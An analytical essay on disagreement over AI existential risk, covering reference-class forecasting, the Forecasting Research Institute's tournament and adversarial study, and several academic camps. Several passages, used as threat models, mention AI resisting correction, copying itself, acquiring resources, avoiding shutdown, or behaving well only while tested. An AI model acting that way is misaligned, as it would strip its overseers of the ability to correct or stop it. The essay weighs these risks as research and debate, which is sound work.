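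The example of the plants shows that a species can cause extinctions without being intelligent, but not that intelligence is harmless. In one respect it helps the other side, because it shows that extinctions can happen without any intent to harm. The argument from dependence is better, but dependence protects people only while it lasts. American farmers needed horses, and around 1915 the country had about 26 million horses and mules. Then tractors replaced them, and by 1960 about three million were left. Richards and colleagues accept that a superintelligent AI might decide people were superfluous if machines ran the mines, power stations, chip factories and shipping without human help. They think such an economy is a long way off and that people could intervene at each step towards it.

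Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon machines could maintain themselves, and whether people would notice the danger and stop in time. The mammoth comparison doesn't help answer either question. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues set out the case for worry without mentioning other species, in steps that critics can dispute directly. Like Bostrom and Russell, they argue that people find it hard to specify what they want, and that a very capable AI with a badly specified goal would have reason to gain resources and resist correction.

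### One case, many classes

Even someone who accepts the species comparison has to decide which species to count. In North America, about 70% of large mammal genera died out around the time humans arrived or soon afterwards, although a changing climate may also have contributed. Worldwide, only about 6% of all mammal species have died out in the past 126,000 years. People are large mammals, which suggests the higher figure, but they are also numerous, adaptable and widespread, like rats, which benefited from the arrival of humans.

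Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Even if both figures were true, a doctor treating an English patient with tuberculosis would not know whether to recommend the island. The doctor could look for records of other English patients with tuberculosis, but advanced AI has no past cases to look up.

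AI is a new technology, one of many things that people have said would end the world, and perhaps a new kind of intelligent being. Suppose two people agree that a new technology has a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity and that a new, more intelligent being has a 30% chance. One is 90% sure that AI is best seen as a technology and arrives at a risk of about 3%. The other is 90% sure that it is more like a new being and arrives at 27%. They agree about the history and differ only in how they weight the two comparisons, which depends on their opinions about AI, so citing history in support of either figure only repeats the disagreement.

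A single percentage also doesn't show how much of the estimate rests on ignorance. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* ("pdoom" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe) illustrates this with a die. If someone knows that one side has a star and that three others might have one, the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6, and giving both numbers is more honest than picking one in between.

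### Reference class tennis

Psychologists have good evidence that past cases can improve a forecast. In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman worked with a team in Israel on a school course about judgement. The members guessed that they would finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked an experienced colleague how similar teams had done, and learned that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. His own team took eight more years. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo later called a forecast from the details of a project the inside view, and a forecast from the record of similar projects the outside view.

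The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued since at least 2005 about whether the outside view works for AI. Yudkowsky (2005) said in a mailing list exchange, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, that no past situation was similar enough and that people tend to choose analogies after deciding on the answer. Hanson suggested collecting predictions of events that the forecaster had called unprecedented and counting how many came true. Yudkowsky asked why Hanson had picked that class rather than predictions about technology or by people whose names end in N.

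By 2010 the argument had moved to the blog Less Wrong, where a contributor called taw wrote that belief in a coming transformation by AI belonged with every other belief in a new world, none of which had come true. Hanson, by contrast, had counted four sudden accelerations in growth, which began with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and calculated that after another such jump the economy might double every week or two. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky called this sort of exchange "reference class tennis". If he had to choose a comparison, he said, he would compare self-improving AI with the origin of life and the arrival of human design, after which very little went on as before. He complained that whichever forecast came true, people could say afterwards that AI had obviously belonged in the reference class that matched it.

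Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for predicting when students will finish their homework. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they said they usually did. Those records covered the same sort of task by the same sort of people. Self-improving AI resembles farming much less than one student essay resembles another, so he preferred to reason about causes and make only vague predictions. Hanson replied that his case had never rested on the growth figures alone, and that Yudkowsky should look at how well earlier forecasters had done with abstractions such as "intelligence". Hanson's reply is a good one, because causal reasoning also has a track record, and long chains of reasoning about the future have often gone wrong.

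People later applied the term "outside view" to almost any reason for doubt. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that only about 20% of the uses he came across involved a reference class. People also used it for trusting experts, extending a trend or feeling that an idea sounded too much like science fiction. He asked them to name the method they were using, because one method's success in forecasts about homework is no reason to trust a different one, such as a feeling that an idea is weird.

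In an interview reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman gave the simpler advice of trying several reference classes. If they agree, the forecast is probably about right. If they disagree, as they do wildly for AI, the forecaster needs to think more.

### Eight weeks of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. About half were specialists, and the rest were superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Participants could earn money by persuading one another, but hardly anyone changed their minds.

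The institute followed this in April and May 2023 with a smaller study of people who disagreed even more. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing with 11 specialists who were worried about AI. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. Both groups estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

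| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| existential catastrophe by 2100, before the discussions | 0.10% | 25% |
| existential catastrophe by 2100, after the discussions | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at nearly all paid mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| world economy grows over 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
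| severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The two sides disagree about how soon AI could overpower people, whether it would develop goals that led it to do so, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to early signs of danger. They disagree little about whether AI will become very capable. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

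Rosenberg and colleagues also found a deeper difference in what each side treats as normal. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. One pointed to old technologies that remained in use despite predictions that they would disappear, and to the Y2K computer fault. Worried participants started from the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they applied this rule to different claims. The sceptics thought it extraordinary that AI would end a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years. For the worried participants, the extraordinary claim was that people would survive alongside something more intelligent than themselves.

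Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said this was because governments and the public had started taking the danger seriously. Another lowered theirs after examining a comparison more closely and learning more about how many species died out after humans arrived.

Participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might narrow the disagreement. The best was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair, a sceptic whose estimate was 0.2% and a worried expert whose estimate was 22.9%, the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average. Other questions mattered to only one side. For example, if most specialists accepted a theoretical solution to the problem of controlling AI, the median worried estimate would fall from 25% to 2%, but the median sceptic's would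 not change.

The gap is as large as it is partly because the institute chose people who disagreed strongly. It found the worried participants through the effective altruism movement and Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Also, nobody has shown that anyone can forecast technology many decades ahead.

Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. Superforecasters on average gave a 9.7% chance to the AI test results that occurred, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute's figure for the AI experts was 24.6%. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI achieved that score in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI's progress, and the superforecasters did so by much more. This is a reason to distrust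 the superforecasters' slow timetable, but it is weaker evidence about whether a capable AI would be dangerous. Across the tournament, people who forecast the near future accurately were no more or less worried about the long run than the rest.

### Framing and prior beliefs

The wording of a question can greatly change the answers of people who have no settled opinion. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it showed others examples of rare events and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million. But the sceptics and the worried experts answered identical questions, so wording cannot explain why they disagreed.

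Framing could still matter in how they broke the problem down. Many sceptics listed the things that would have to go wrong. With five steps, each 25% likely given the ones before it, the chance of catastrophe is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. Several worried participants listed the things that would have to go right. With five of those, each 95% likely, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. These numbers are invented, but the results are close to the two medians, and none of the inputs is obviously unreasonable. The first method leaves out other routes to disaster and the second leaves out other routes to safety, so anyone who tried both and got such different answers would know that at least one list was incomplete.

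Prior beliefs probably explain more. Suppose a discovery is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. By Bayes's rule, it would raise a sceptic's estimate of the risk from 0.12% to about 1.2%, and a worried expert's from 20% to about 71%. Both would have responded to the evidence in the same way, but the gap between them would have grown from 20 percentage points to 70. After three such independent discoveries, their estimates would be about 55% and 99.6%. The participants encountered no comparable evidence in their eight weeks of conversation.

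Sceptics also gave less weight to long theoretical arguments. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested that worried people rely on such arguments because they are predicting a break with the past, and so must explain why precedent will not hold. Another commenter agreed but thought this did not help their case, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong whatever the reason for making them. That is a fair reason to start with a low estimate, but it does not show which step in a particular argument is wrong.

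### Transformationalists and skeptics

In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the Georgetown University political scientists Fisher and Severini leave aside whether AI will do good or harm and ask why people disagree about whether it will transform society at all. "Transformationalists" expect that it will, and "skeptics" doubt it. Each camp has a strong and a weak version. Ray Kurzweil is a strong transformationalist because he thinks the change is inevitable, while Nick Bostrom is a weak one because he thinks it is only likely. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can usefully forecast technology so far ahead. Weak skeptics, like transformationalists, make long-range forecasts, but they expect slower growth.

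According to Fisher and Severini, the camps differ on three questions: whether something that is not alive can be intelligent, how far ahead people can sensibly predict, and whether technology will keep growing exponentially. Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have disagreed for years about the last question. Kurzweil thinks the growth is exponential, while Modis thinks it is the steep part of an S-shaped curve that will flatten out.

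Early data can rarely settle that argument. Something that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 32 after five years, while an S-curve with the same start, the same initial growth and a ceiling of 1,000 reaches 31. After twelve years the first has passed 4,000 and the second is at about 800. Both camps have made mistakes with such curves. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, reasoning partly from the growth of coal production, expected progress to become almost infinitely fast by 2025. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to American internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%, but it has since passed 90%.

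Fisher and Severini go too far when they conclude that none of the three questions is open to scientific proof. Whether a machine is "really" intelligent may be a matter of philosophy, but a machine that can plan a cyberattack is dangerous either way. The question about growth is partly empirical. Fisher and Severini cite economists who argued that AI trained on human work might only imitate it, so self-improving AI could prove illusory. AI's recent mathematical proofs count against the idea that it can only imitate, although they don't show that progress will continue.

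They are more persuasive about competition. If governments and companies believe that transformative AI is inevitable, each has a reason to build it before its rivals do, which makes it more likely to be built.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, divide the field into three camps and examine a manifesto from each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns of extinction and wants an international "off switch". Marc Andreessen calls for faster growth and dismisses critics as Luddites. DAIR, Gebru's institute, wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three treat AI's course as fixed and so leave governments with fewer options. Their own account contradicts this, since an off switch and a right of refusal both assume that people can change course. Examining three manifestos also cannot show how they affected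 what governments did.

### What computer scientists leave out

Milton Mueller, who studies technology policy at Georgia Tech, blames much of the alarm about AI on computer scientists who are so impressed by how well it works that they fail to consider its social and historical context. In a 2025 article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, he argues that AI is not the existential threat they describe, because laws, institutions and human choices shape what any technology becomes.

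The forecasting study partly supports him, because of the initially worried participants who became less worried, half had noticed society responding. Historians of electricity also know more than most programmers about how long a new technology takes to change a workplace. But that history concerns machines that people operated. If AI begins to act for long periods without supervision, it will be a weaker guide, and computer scientists are best placed to find out whether that is happening.

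In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (10 November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a position that does not fit neatly into either of Fisher and Severini's camps. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of change in people and organisations will determine when its effects arrive. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematical proofs, and on open-ended ones. They want institutions to reform, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

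This is close to the electricity comparison, which Narayanan and Kapoor had used the year before, but with much faster improvement in the technology. It fits what has happened so far quite well, since AI spread fastest in programming, where a computer can test the result within seconds. The hardest case for their view is AI research, which has both kinds of task. A program can check whether new code runs faster, but not whether a research idea is worth two years' work. If AI also becomes good at choosing the ideas, slow organisations will delay the effects much less, at least inside the laboratories.

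### Where more history would help

Better comparisons could narrow the disagreement about how fast AI spreads. Researchers could measure how deeply companies have reorganised around AI and compare the results with the same measurements for electricity, computers and the internet. They could do the same for the wages of displaced workers, or for how quickly governments acted on early warnings about other technologies. The forecasters who lowered their estimates in 2023 had seen only a few weeks of political attention. A record of how often such attention led to lasting rules, and how often those rules worked, would have given them better evidence.

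Historical and cultural analogies cannot show whether an AI that behaves well in tests would still do so once it no longer needed people. This applies to the false alarms about overpopulation, the nuclear precedent and Maciej Cegłowski's remarks about cults. Researchers can learn more by testing the models and by tracking how much of AI's supply chain can run without people.

People may be able to agree on what to do before those results arrive. One of the sceptics in the forecasting study wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying were both "too damn high", so they should bring the same policy response.
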